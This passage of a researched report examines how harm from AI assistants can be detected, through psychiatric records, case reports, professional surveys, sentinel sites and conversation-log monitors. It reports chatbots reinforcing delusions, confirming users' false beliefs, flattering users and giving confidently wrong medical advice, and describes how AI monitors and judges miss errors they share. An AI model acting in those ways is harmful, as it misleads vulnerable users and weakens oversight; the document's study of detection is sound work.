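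## Learning from clinicians and advisers

Clinicians and advisers usually see the consequence of an AI assistant's behavior first, such as psychosis, a tax penalty or an eviction notice. Nothing about the consequence shows that an AI was involved, so they find out only if the client mentions it or they ask. Librarians, by contrast, see the mistake itself when a patron requests a book that an assistant made up.

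Few clinicians and advisers seem to ask routinely whether people have used AI. Baljit Badesha of the advice agency Nucleus Legal Advice said in *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector* (2026), a webinar by the British anti-poverty charity CPAG, that his staff had never challenged clients about using AI to write to them. The staff can often tell anyway, because someone who sent a long, fluent email turns out to speak little English. Clinicians have no such clue when a patient has stopped a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

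### Searching ten million psychiatric notes

Clinicians sometimes write down what patients tell them about chatbots. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for such remarks in the records of a Danish psychiatric service that covers a region of about 1.4 million residents, and reported the study in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. Petrova (2026) describes their method in *AI and mental health*.

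The records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read these notes for signs that chatbot use had contributed to symptoms, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

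They identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-harm, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few patients became more manic or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

The readers relied on clinicians' notes of what patients had said. They also worked with Østergaard, who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use. Using two independent readers helps guard against slips, but not against an expectation they share, such as that chatbots worsen delusions.

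Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 psychiatric patients used a chatbot, so the 38 cases do not show that chatbots harm 0.07% of psychiatric patients. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, notes that estimates of use in clinical populations are largely missing. Staff in Denmark did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case counted only if the patient brought one up and the clinician recorded it using one of the listed search terms. The search would have missed a note that called the chatbot only "Gemini". It also covers almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

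Dividing 38 by the 126 patients with a relevant note gives 30%, which is no better, because clinicians are probably more likely to record chatbot use that worries them. Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg, and many others probably went unrecorded. But 38 is not a firm minimum, since some of these patients might have got worse even without a chatbot.

The number of notes describing potential harm rose clearly over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Suppose chatbots harm 100 of the region's patients every year. If clinicians record 2% of the cases in the first year and 10% in the third, the count rises from two to ten even though the number of patients harmed stays the same. The count could rise in the same way if more patients used chatbots or if chatbots became more harmful.

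The trend will soon become even harder to interpret, because clinicians who start asking patients about AI use will find cases they would have missed the year before. Asking is good for patients, though. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports on a JAMA Psychiatry article that urges therapists to do so, and epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) gives clinicians the same advice.

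### What one well-described case can establish

The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had only one patient, but they could examine him closely. His chloride reading was 126 millimoles per liter, above the normal maximum of 108, but it was false because the hospital's test registers large amounts of bromide as chloride. The doctors ruled out other explanations for his results, and a dedicated test eventually showed 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter of blood, more than 230 times the upper end of the reference range. On his first day in hospital, he hallucinated and tried to escape. His psychotic symptoms improved over three weeks as his chloride reading returned to normal, and he was still stable without antipsychotic medication two weeks after he left.

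*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives very strong evidence that bromide poisoned the patient. The link to ChatGPT rests on his own account. He had studied nutrition in college, read about the dangers of salt, and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors add that this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

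ChatGPT may have recommended a poison as food, or it may have answered a chemistry question correctly and the man misapplied the answer. The doctors needed the conversation to tell which had happened, but they never saw it. When they tested ChatGPT 3.5, its reply included a note that context mattered but no question about why they wanted to know.

Retellings tend to drop the uncertainty about ChatGPT's answer. Drummond, in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, writes that the man "was told" the swap was a good choice. When a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*).

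Other doctors can learn what to look for from a single case, even though one case isn't enough to estimate how often the problem occurs. A doctor who sees a strangely high chloride reading in a newly paranoid patient now has a reason to ask about salt substitutes and chatbots.

In a London case, the doctors had the chatbot conversation, but the cause was less certain. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot assured her that someone she liked felt the same way and suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness. Formal rules for judging the cause of a single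 case can help to weigh such facts, but they can't make up for missing information.

To get better evidence, clinicians have to ask patients about more than whether they use a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not what they told the chatbot. Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, suggests asking which models patients use, what for and how often, and how this use affects their work and relationships.

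### What other professionals have reported

For most other professions, the only evidence is surveys and anecdotes. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI for their own health care.

Surveys of professionals are easy to misread as surveys of patients. In an April 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 77% of psychologists said their patients were using AI (Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*). If every psychologist had 50 patients and only 3% of patients mentioned AI, about 78% of psychologists would have at least one patient who mentioned it. In a much smaller survey with 97 responses, only a third of mental health professionals had encountered patients who used AI for mental health (JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*).

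The New York Times heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative (Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026)). One forensic psychiatrist counted two cases among about 30 people she had evaluated in a year. Her count at least has a denominator, but people who need a forensic evaluation are very unlike ordinary chatbot users.

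Poison centers could count cases involving chatbots fairly easily because they already keep national statistics. According to webPOISONCONTROL, 55 US centers handled 2,092,689 human exposures by phone in 2024. So far, the centers' public statements about chatbots are mostly warnings. Drummond, writing for a Virginia hospital system with a poison center, mentions a man in Japan who started vomiting within 30 minutes of eating mushrooms that an AI had called edible, and a 19-year-old Californian who died after combining kratom and Xanax. *California Poison Control System warns*, in Lassen News, appears to cite the same death. Neither article gives a number of cases.

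Published counts from pharmacists are even harder to find. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found that people asked ChatGPT about beauty products, vitamins and supplements more than about birth control or medicines for quitting smoking. That finding could help pharmacists decide which customers to ask about ChatGPT use, but it does not show how many people the answers harmed.

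The evidence from tax advisers comes largely from a poll by Dext, which sells accounting software. Quinn's *AI Tax Advice Could Sink Businesses, Accountants Warn* reports that half of the 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers polled knew of businesses that had lost money through AI advice, though several may have been thinking of the same business. There are also individual cases, such as two Romanians who had to pay penalties and interest after chatbots misinformed them about their taxes (OECD's *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026)).

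The evidence from lawyers is mostly opinion. More than three-quarters of lawyers in a LexisNexis survey believed AI was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law (Legal Futures' *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*). The University of Sussex's *AI as a Legal Advisor* describes a client who knew she had the right to go to court, so she was set on doing so and had not considered mediation. Checking only whether the law was stated correctly would not have revealed this problem.

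Badesha describes a similar problem with debt relief orders, which can clear the debts of people in England and Wales who have low incomes and few assets. Some clients arrive at his agency having already decided they want one. His advisers then have to go back and ask about the client's tenancy and landlord, because an order can affect the client's housing and even leave them homeless. A chatbot could describe the order accurately and still miss this risk if the client asked only about debts. Badesha gives no figures.

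Consumer organizations have tested AI answers instead of following clients. The British consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, although only visitors who need a visa must have it. The Open Data Institute tested models on more than 22,000 synthetic questions about public services. These tests reveal mistakes but don't show what happened to people who believed them. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) tries to count harm, but it is consumer research by a price comparison site and misses harm that nobody noticed.

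### Asking every client the same question

The makers of the hypothetical medicines assistant could ask pharmacists to report any cases they see. Drug regulators call this *stimulated reporting*. According to the FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), it brings in more reports but cannot produce accurate incidence rates, because professionals still choose what to report. In *sentinel surveillance*, staff at a small, stable group of sites ask every client the same question, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

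Eight pharmacies, two general practices, an emergency department and a poison center would make a reasonable start. The organizers should choose sites for their mix of clients rather than their interest in AI, and keep the same sites from year to year. They should report the emergency department's results separately because its clients are already ill.

Staff would ask each client, "In the past three months, where have you looked for information about your medicines?" They would then read out a list: the leaflet, a doctor or pharmacist, friends or family, an internet search, an AI summary above the search results, and an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. As at the reference desk, asking about sources in general is likely to work better than asking about AI. The AI summary needs its own entry because many people will take it for an ordinary Google result.

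Anyone who had used a source would get a second question: "Did you start, stop or change anything because of it, or decide whether to get help?" If the source was an AI, staff would also ask which one and whether they could see the conversation. A pharmacist would give each case one of these codes:

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The client did nothing differently | Looked up what a tablet is for |
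| Harmless change | The client changed something unimportant | Took a vitamin in the morning instead of the evening |
| Helpful change | The answer led to better or earlier care | Called a poison center after taking the wrong medicine |
| Risk caught in time | The client planned or took a dangerous step but came to no harm | Bought ibuprofen while taking lithium |
| Possible harm | The client took a dangerous step and became ill | Took ibuprofen with lithium and developed shaky hands |
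| Cannot tell | The client does not remember the answer, or the pharmacist cannot judge it | "It said something about my kidneys" |

The pharmacist should not record "No change" for a client who stayed home because an assistant called a symptom harmless, since the client decided not to get help.

Suppose the sites ask 12,000 clients in three months. Of these, 1,200 have consulted an AI assistant about a medicine, and 300 have changed something as a result. The pharmacists code 12 of the changes as dangerous, meaning a risk or possible harm, and 60 as helpful. That is one dangerous change per 1,000 clients, or ten per 1,000 assistant users. A year later, 1,800 of 12,000 clients have used an assistant, and the pharmacists find 18 dangerous changes. The rate per client has risen by half, but the rate per user is the same, so the sites have no evidence that assistants became more dangerous.

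Even the rise from 12 to 18 could be chance, because a true average of 12 would regularly produce counts from 6 to 19. The FDA guidance lists small numbers among the main weaknesses of sentinel sites, along with selection bias and cost. Staff at twelve sites might learn a lot about common mistakes without ever meeting someone who received a rare but deadly answer.

The guidance also suggests finding some serious cases by having computers flag abnormal laboratory results. A hospital could flag every high lithium level and have staff ask those patients the sentinel questions. They would catch the man with shaky hands as soon as he had a blood test, even if he blamed coffee for the shaking. Staff should ask patients with normal levels the same questions. If 20% of patients with high levels had asked an assistant about painkillers, and only 5% of the others had, somebody should investigate the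 difference.

### Workload, confidentiality and attitudes to AI

The 12 sites would spend about 157 hours on this over three months, or about an hour a week per site, if the first question takes 20 seconds, the follow-up for assistant users takes two minutes, and coding each change takes ten minutes. A site that cannot manage this could ask everyone during certain weeks only, as a busy reference desk might.

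Professionals already spend time on AI mistakes without anyone recording what they find. Of the accountants in the Dext poll who encounter such mistakes, 93% estimate that they spend up to ten hours a month correcting them (CFOtech UK). Badesha's agency receives long emails that clients have written with ChatGPT. These emails present only the strengths of a case, and staff have to work out what the client needs. If a site coded this work as staff did it, the resulting records would be somewhat useful.

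Clients may not want to answer. Drummond lists apparent anonymity as one reason people ask an AI instead of a poison center, and somebody who mixed illegal drugs may be reluctant to explain where the idea came from. The sites should keep names to themselves, share only the codes, and get separate permission before sharing any conversation. They should also publish how many clients refused. Legal advisers need extra care because some clients paste their lawyer's confidential advice into the free version of ChatGPT, as Ritchie (2026) describes in *When Clients Bring Their Own AI*.

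Some professionals have reasons to dislike AI and others like it, and either attitude could bias how they code cases. *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (Peck, 2026) reports that lawyers worry about bad advice from chatbots and about the future of the billable hour. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists, found that most did not use AI in their practice but that many of those who did were optimistic about it. A pharmacist who is hostile to AI might code every odd decision as possible harm, while an enthusiastic one might blame the client for misunderstanding.

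The list of sources offers a partial remedy. A second pharmacist could code the same cases without knowing whether the advice came from an AI, a website or a relative. Comparing the results by source would also show whether people who followed an AI assistant's advice did worse than people who followed other advice.

### People who never see a professional

Badesha thinks chatbots work for the vast majority of ordinary queries, and that the people who end up at advice agencies either have used one and made things worse or have complicated problems. If he is right, advisers see an unrepresentative sample of users. For example, if 1,000 people ask an assistant about their debts, 900 might get good advice and 100 bad. If 45 of the 900 and 60 of the 100 later see an adviser, 57% of the assistant users that adviser sees will have had bad advice, compared with 10% of all 1,000. The adviser will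 never hear of the other 40 people who got bad advice.

A survey can reach some of the people who don't go to a clinician or adviser. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes an online survey of 3,287 people in the UK, 1,428 of whom had had a legal dispute in the past two years. Of these, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, and only 6% of that group, about 14 people, had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have used Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.

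The survey suggests that chatbots rarely replace all other help, though some of the other sources were search engines or friends. Chatbot users were younger and may have had different disputes, so the survey does not show that chatbots kept people away from solicitors. It also missed people who are not online and people who never realized they had a legal problem because a chatbot told them they had no case.

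*The public health win hiding in plain sight* reports that contacts with poison centers have declined since the 2010s, probably because people look things up online, while the average case has become more severe. If people with minor worries stop calling, the average case will be more severe even if no more people are being poisoned. Sentinel sites should therefore publish their total number of clients alongside the rates, so that readers can see any fall in visits.

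Good results are also easy to miss when people have no reason to see a professional afterwards. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and another 20 had used them for practical tasks. A form limited to harm would have left them out. Legal advisers would likewise miss the people in the JUSTICE survey who used chatbots to draft complaints or understand an email from their own lawyer, if they never heard from them. Rutgers Health describes an AI platform advising a pregnant woman to contact poison control after she took the wrong medicine. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, sees AI as a way to help people who would otherwise get no legal help, but finds that consumers lack clear ways to complain when it goes wrong.

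The company behind the medicines assistant could offer a random sample of its users a free medicines review with a pharmacist. This would reach more of the people whom clinicians don't otherwise see. Many users would decline, but the pharmacist would meet some who felt fine and had no plans to see anyone, even though they were taking a risky combination such as ibuprofen with lithium.

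## Reading conversation logs for failures users do not mention

The company behind an assistant already has its users' conversations, so it can look for failures without waiting for users to press a button or visit a pharmacist. *Passive telemetry* is the data that a system records while people use it, such as transcripts, ratings, repeated questions and abandoned sessions, without anyone filing a report. It covers every user, including those who feel fine and never see a professional. Finding 2,000 dangerous answers among a million is hard when most people who received the dangerous ones carried on as normal.

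Ordinary software monitoring won't find failures that users don't mention. Engineers typically watch error rates, response times and whether the service is running. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these measures show whether a response arrived but not whether it was correct. If the hypothetical medicines assistant takes less than two seconds to tell a man on lithium that he can take ibuprofen, it passes all three checks.

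### Ratings, reactions and content

Explicit ratings are the simplest signal in the logs, but users rarely give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant. The developers rated only about 0.6% of turns. A language model detected approval or annoyance in what they typed next in about 8% of turns, and most of it was annoyance. Two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

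Users also react without meaning to give feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for four negative reactions: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. In long conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, found 36% of the feedback the researchers had marked, and 61% of its flags were right. Praise can also mislead, because some users praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

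*TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that combines many such signs, including thumbs-down ratings, abandoned sessions, repetition and negative sentiment, and passes suspicious sessions on for diagnosis. All of these signs appear only when the user or the software reacts to a problem. A different kind of classifier checks whether the assistant's answer is right.

| Signal | What it shows about satisfaction | What it shows about correctness | The man on lithium |
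|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The opinion of the few who give one | Little, unless the user can check the answer | No rating, or thumbs-up |
| Rephrasing or correcting | Often dissatisfaction, sometimes just a new idea | Something, if the user knows the subject | Does neither |
| Leaving | Could be satisfied or fed up | Almost nothing | Leaves with the answer he wanted |
| Classifier that reads the user's messages | An estimate of the user's mood | Little | "Thanks, that helps" |
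| Classifier that reads the answer | Nothing directly | As much as the classifier knows about medicines | A flag, if it knows about the interaction |

Nam and colleagues make the same distinction for developers, who may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. But developers can run the code, so their annoyance is better evidence about correctness than a patient's would be.

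Even dissatisfaction is hard to detect in conversation logs. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer, so random flags would be right 17.8% of the time. The best detectors scored about 33% on a measure that averages how often flags are right across strict and loose settings. Some complaints were easier to detect when the detector also saw the user's previous message. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". But a detector that also saw the assistant's previous answer could mistake an ordinary change of topic for dissatisfaction. The dataset is small, so a larger one might give better results.

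Findings about user satisfaction are easy to mistake for findings about accuracy. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. In a passage quoted by National Review, they report that messages asking for information or advice consistently rated higher for "quality". The ratings came from users and from a classifier that measures user satisfaction. People who ask for information often can't check it, so these ratings could be high even if many answers were wrong.

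The human judgments used to validate such a classifier may also be unreliable. In Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, people who rated the quality of 149 conversations hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree.

### Invisible failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had AI models judge whole conversations instead of relying on users' reactions. They call a failure *invisible* if something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after removing immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit material. WildChat is a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT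 in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 first tagged each chat turn by turn, choosing from 50 tags for the assistant's behavior, such as a factual error, and 13 for the user's, such as frustration. Opus 4.6 then received a short report that listed the tags and showed where the models disagreed, but did not include the chat itself. From this report, it decided whether the chat contained a failure and whether the user had reacted.

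| Judgment | Chats | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Visible: the user noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible: the user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

A monitor that detected only complaints, corrections and annoyance would catch 12% of the 62,557 failed chats, or 21% if it also caught the mixed ones.

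Three types of failure were by far the most common, and a chat could have more than one. In a *walkaway*, the user stops before reaching their goal and doesn't say so. In a *silent mismatch*, the assistant gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a *confidence trap*, it gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it, as the man on lithium did. In the rarer types, the chat drifts away from the user's goal or repeats itself without progress, or the assistant contradicts itself or only partly recovers from a mistake. Only ten chats had a failure that the models could not explain.

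Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. This fits the idea of credence goods, because a programmer finds out quickly when code doesn't run. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying more about subjects with few visible failures, where users may be missing the mistakes.

### How much the 79% depends on the method

Of the 100,000 chats, 63% contained just one message from the user. These users never replied to the AI's output, so a failure in one of their chats would almost certainly count as invisible. In longer chats, 50% of failures were invisible. If nearly all the visible and mixed failures came from longer chats, then roughly 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures came from chats with a single user message.

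The 79% still helps a company estimate how many failures its complaint detector would miss. It is a poor estimate of how many failures users don't notice, because someone who saw at once that an answer was useless may have closed the window and tried a search engine without complaining.

Leaving can also mean success. A person who asks how many tablets are safe in a day, reads the answer and leaves has probably got what they came for. The models had trouble telling the two apart. Walkaways were the most common type of failure, but when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the chats themselves, they agreed on whether to apply that label only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16.

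Overall, in a sample of 10,000 chats, the two models agreed on 86% of judgments about failure (kappa 0.62) when both read the chats, and on 94% (kappa 0.84) when both read the same report of tags. But two models reading the same report will tend to agree even if it is wrong. For the factual-error tag, which matters most for medicines, the kappa was only 0.49. Potts and Sudhof read many chats while developing their categories, but these figures compare one model with another, not with an expert.

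The chats also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are very old. To see whether the pattern persists in newer models, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the messages from 2,000 single-message chats. Failures fell from 41.7% to less than 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain. A 41.7% failure rate in single-message chats is hard to reconcile with 63% for all chats, because about 98% of the longer chats would need to have failed. Opus 4.6 was also judging its own answers and those of similarly capable models. The finding that failures remain invisible adds little, because no user saw the new answers or could object to them.

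Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, a company that works on this problem, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary monitoring misses most failures. They have published their code and data, which lets others check the labels.

### Skilled users complain more

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a follow-up by Potts and Sudhof, compares users by how skillfully they worked with ChatGPT. Its main analysis covers 20,969 chats from 2023 to 2025. Among the least skilled users, 24% of chats contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most skilled, 64% of chats contained a failure, but only 22.1% of those failures were invisible. Skilled users took on harder tasks, which gave ChatGPT more chances to fail, and they pushed back when it did.

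The contrast is smaller when measured per chat. About 21% of the least skilled users' chats contained an invisible failure, compared with 14% of the most skilled users' chats. The method also produces some of this difference, because a model rated each user's skill from the same chat and counted repeated refinement of answers as a sign of skill. A user who asked one question and left had little chance to be rated as skilled or to complain.

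The study measured users' skill with AI rather than their knowledge of the subject, and an experienced ChatGPT user may still know nothing about lithium. But if the pattern holds, a company that uses complaints to decide what to fix will mostly fix problems that affect its most skilled users.

### Misleading conversations with good ratings

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs (*reality distortion*), let the AI decide what is right or wrong for them (*value judgment distortion*), or hand over personal decisions and actions to it (*action distortion*).

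The researchers analyzed users' conversations with automated tools and did not read them. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and summarized the relevant behavior. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group in general terms.

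More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a severe case as moderate counts as agreement. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem.

Anthropic reports in its summary that the potential for severe distortion of reality appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and of actions in 1 in 6,000. For example, if a user feared having a rare disease because of generic symptoms and Claude confirmed the self-diagnosis without caveats, the potential for reality distortion would be severe. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what users already believed, and rarely by outright fabrication.

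These rates cover conversations that could mislead someone, whether or not harm was confirmed. The researchers also looked for evidence that users had been affected, and found signs of actual reality distortion, such as acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They found signs of actual action distortion, such as regret at having sent a message Claude had written, in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect an effect only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

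The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, partly because many of these users expressed regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave better ratings than average.

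People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, the results suggest that monitoring for falling ratings is a poor way to detect harm. OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users seemed to like it, and an assistant's ratings might likewise rise if it confirmed more false beliefs. Even waiting until people have acted may not help if they still believe what the assistant told them.

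An example with invented ratings shows how little such an alarm might detect. If users of the medicines assistant rated 0.6% of answers, as the Google developers did, the company would get 6,000 ratings a month, about 12 of them for dangerous answers. Suppose 20% of all ratings were thumbs-down, but only 15% of ratings for dangerous answers were. A pharmacist who read all 1,200 answers with a thumbs-down would expect to find about two dangerous ones, or one in 670, compared with one in 500 from reading answers at random. If the number of dangerous answers doubled, the company would get about 12 more ratings for them, of which only about two would be thumbs-down.

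### What people noticed before the monitors

Automated monitors missed many problems even in services that engineers watched closely. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites the 38.3% figure as evidence that automated detection isn't enough.

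This is true, but most of these incidents were service or deployment failures rather than anything like a wrong answer about lithium. Among the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments, for example of a model that a customer had fine-tuned. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, which included poor answers and faulty content filters. One cause of invalid output was faulty hardware that made a model produce gibberish. Users often reported invalid output, presumably because they could see the problem.

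The 38.3% therefore shows that monitors missed many failures that people could recognize. It doesn't cover failures that people couldn't recognize, because Microsoft could record an incident only after someone noticed it. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of service. Monitoring has probably improved since.

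*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports a similar experience with an AI system that had 4,286 automated tests. A person looking at the product from a user's perspective found more silent failures than the tests did, so the team began doing this for 30 minutes every week. But that person knew what the product was supposed to do, while a patient reading an answer about lithium doesn't know what the answer should say.

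### Why most alarms would be false

A classifier that reads the answers could flag the lithium answer even if the user was delighted with it. Suppose the company builds a good one for its medicines assistant. The classifier flags 80% of dangerous answers (its *sensitivity*) and leaves alone 99% of harmless ones (its *specificity*).

The classifier flags 1,600 of the 2,000 dangerous answers each month and misses the other 400. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 998,000 harmless answers, or 9,980. Only about 14% of the company's 11,580 flags are right, because there are 499 harmless answers for every dangerous one.

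| Change to the example | Dangerous answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 9,980 | 14% |
| Sensitivity rises to 95% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 16% |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 1,600 | 998 | 62% |
| The assistant improves and gives only 200 dangerous answers | 160 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
| The classifier checks only 100,000 answers about combining medicines, of which 1,000 are dangerous | 800 | 990 | 45% |

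The flags are still very useful. A pharmacist would find one dangerous answer in every seven flagged, compared with one in 500 chosen at random and one in 26 found through the follow-up message that asked whether a professional had disagreed. At three minutes each, checking every flag would take about 580 hours a month, the work of nearly four full-time pharmacists. Finding 1,600 dangerous answers by reading at random would take about 40,000 hours.

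A company with one pharmacist could check a random quarter of the flags, or run the classifier only where mistakes are most likely. The last row of the table shows that the second option makes the flags much more reliable, but the classifier would then never be run on the other 1,000 dangerous answers.

The company should not use the number of flags as an estimate of the number of dangerous answers, because 11,580 is almost six times the true number. It also should not automatically warn every user with a flagged answer, because six out of seven warnings would be wrong and users might learn to ignore them.

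The fourth row shows that a smaller share of flags is right when the assistant improves. If it makes a tenth as many dangerous errors and the classifier stays the same, only one flag in 63 is right. The company may conclude that its classifier has got worse, although the number of false alarms has barely changed.

For the same reason, a company can't assume that a classifier's precision (the share of flags that are right) will be the same on its own logs as it was in a test. GPT-4o-mini's 61% precision was measured on conversations full of feedback. It would be far lower if the classifier were looking for something that occurred once in 500 answers. The company needs experts to label a sample of its own answers before it can rely on figures such as 80% and 99%.

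A second classifier could check the flags from the first. If it kept 80% of the correct flags and only 10% of the false ones, 1,280 correct and 998 false flags would remain, so 56% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

### When the monitor shares the assistant's mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used some models to judge others' answers and found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company or family.

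Adding more AI judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 test items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A company that accepted every answer approved by all nine judges would still accept some wrong ones.

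Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on which of two answers was better, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. The earlier study found a stronger effect within families, but it tested whether answers were correct. The newer paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

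Shared errors also mean that a classifier with 80% sensitivity may not have an 80% chance of catching each dangerous answer. The 400 missed answers might consist of the same few mistakes, repeated many times. If the classifier also treats ibuprofen as safe with lithium, it will miss every answer that makes this mistake, and the company will see no flags about lithium even while it sees many about other medicines.

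The company could compare answers with a source that isn't a language model, such as a pharmacist's list of dangerous drug combinations. Software could search for every conversation that mentions both lithium and ibuprofen, regardless of how the classifier rated the answer. But this would find only dangers already on the list, and only if the user mentioned both medicines.

AI monitors can also fail because of ordinary bugs. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a language model reviewed the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but a fault in how it sampled the output also made it report text as cut off when it wasn't. The paper concludes that a monitor needs as much testing as the system it monitors. One way to test a monitor is to plant known errors and see whether it finds them.

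### What happens after the conversation

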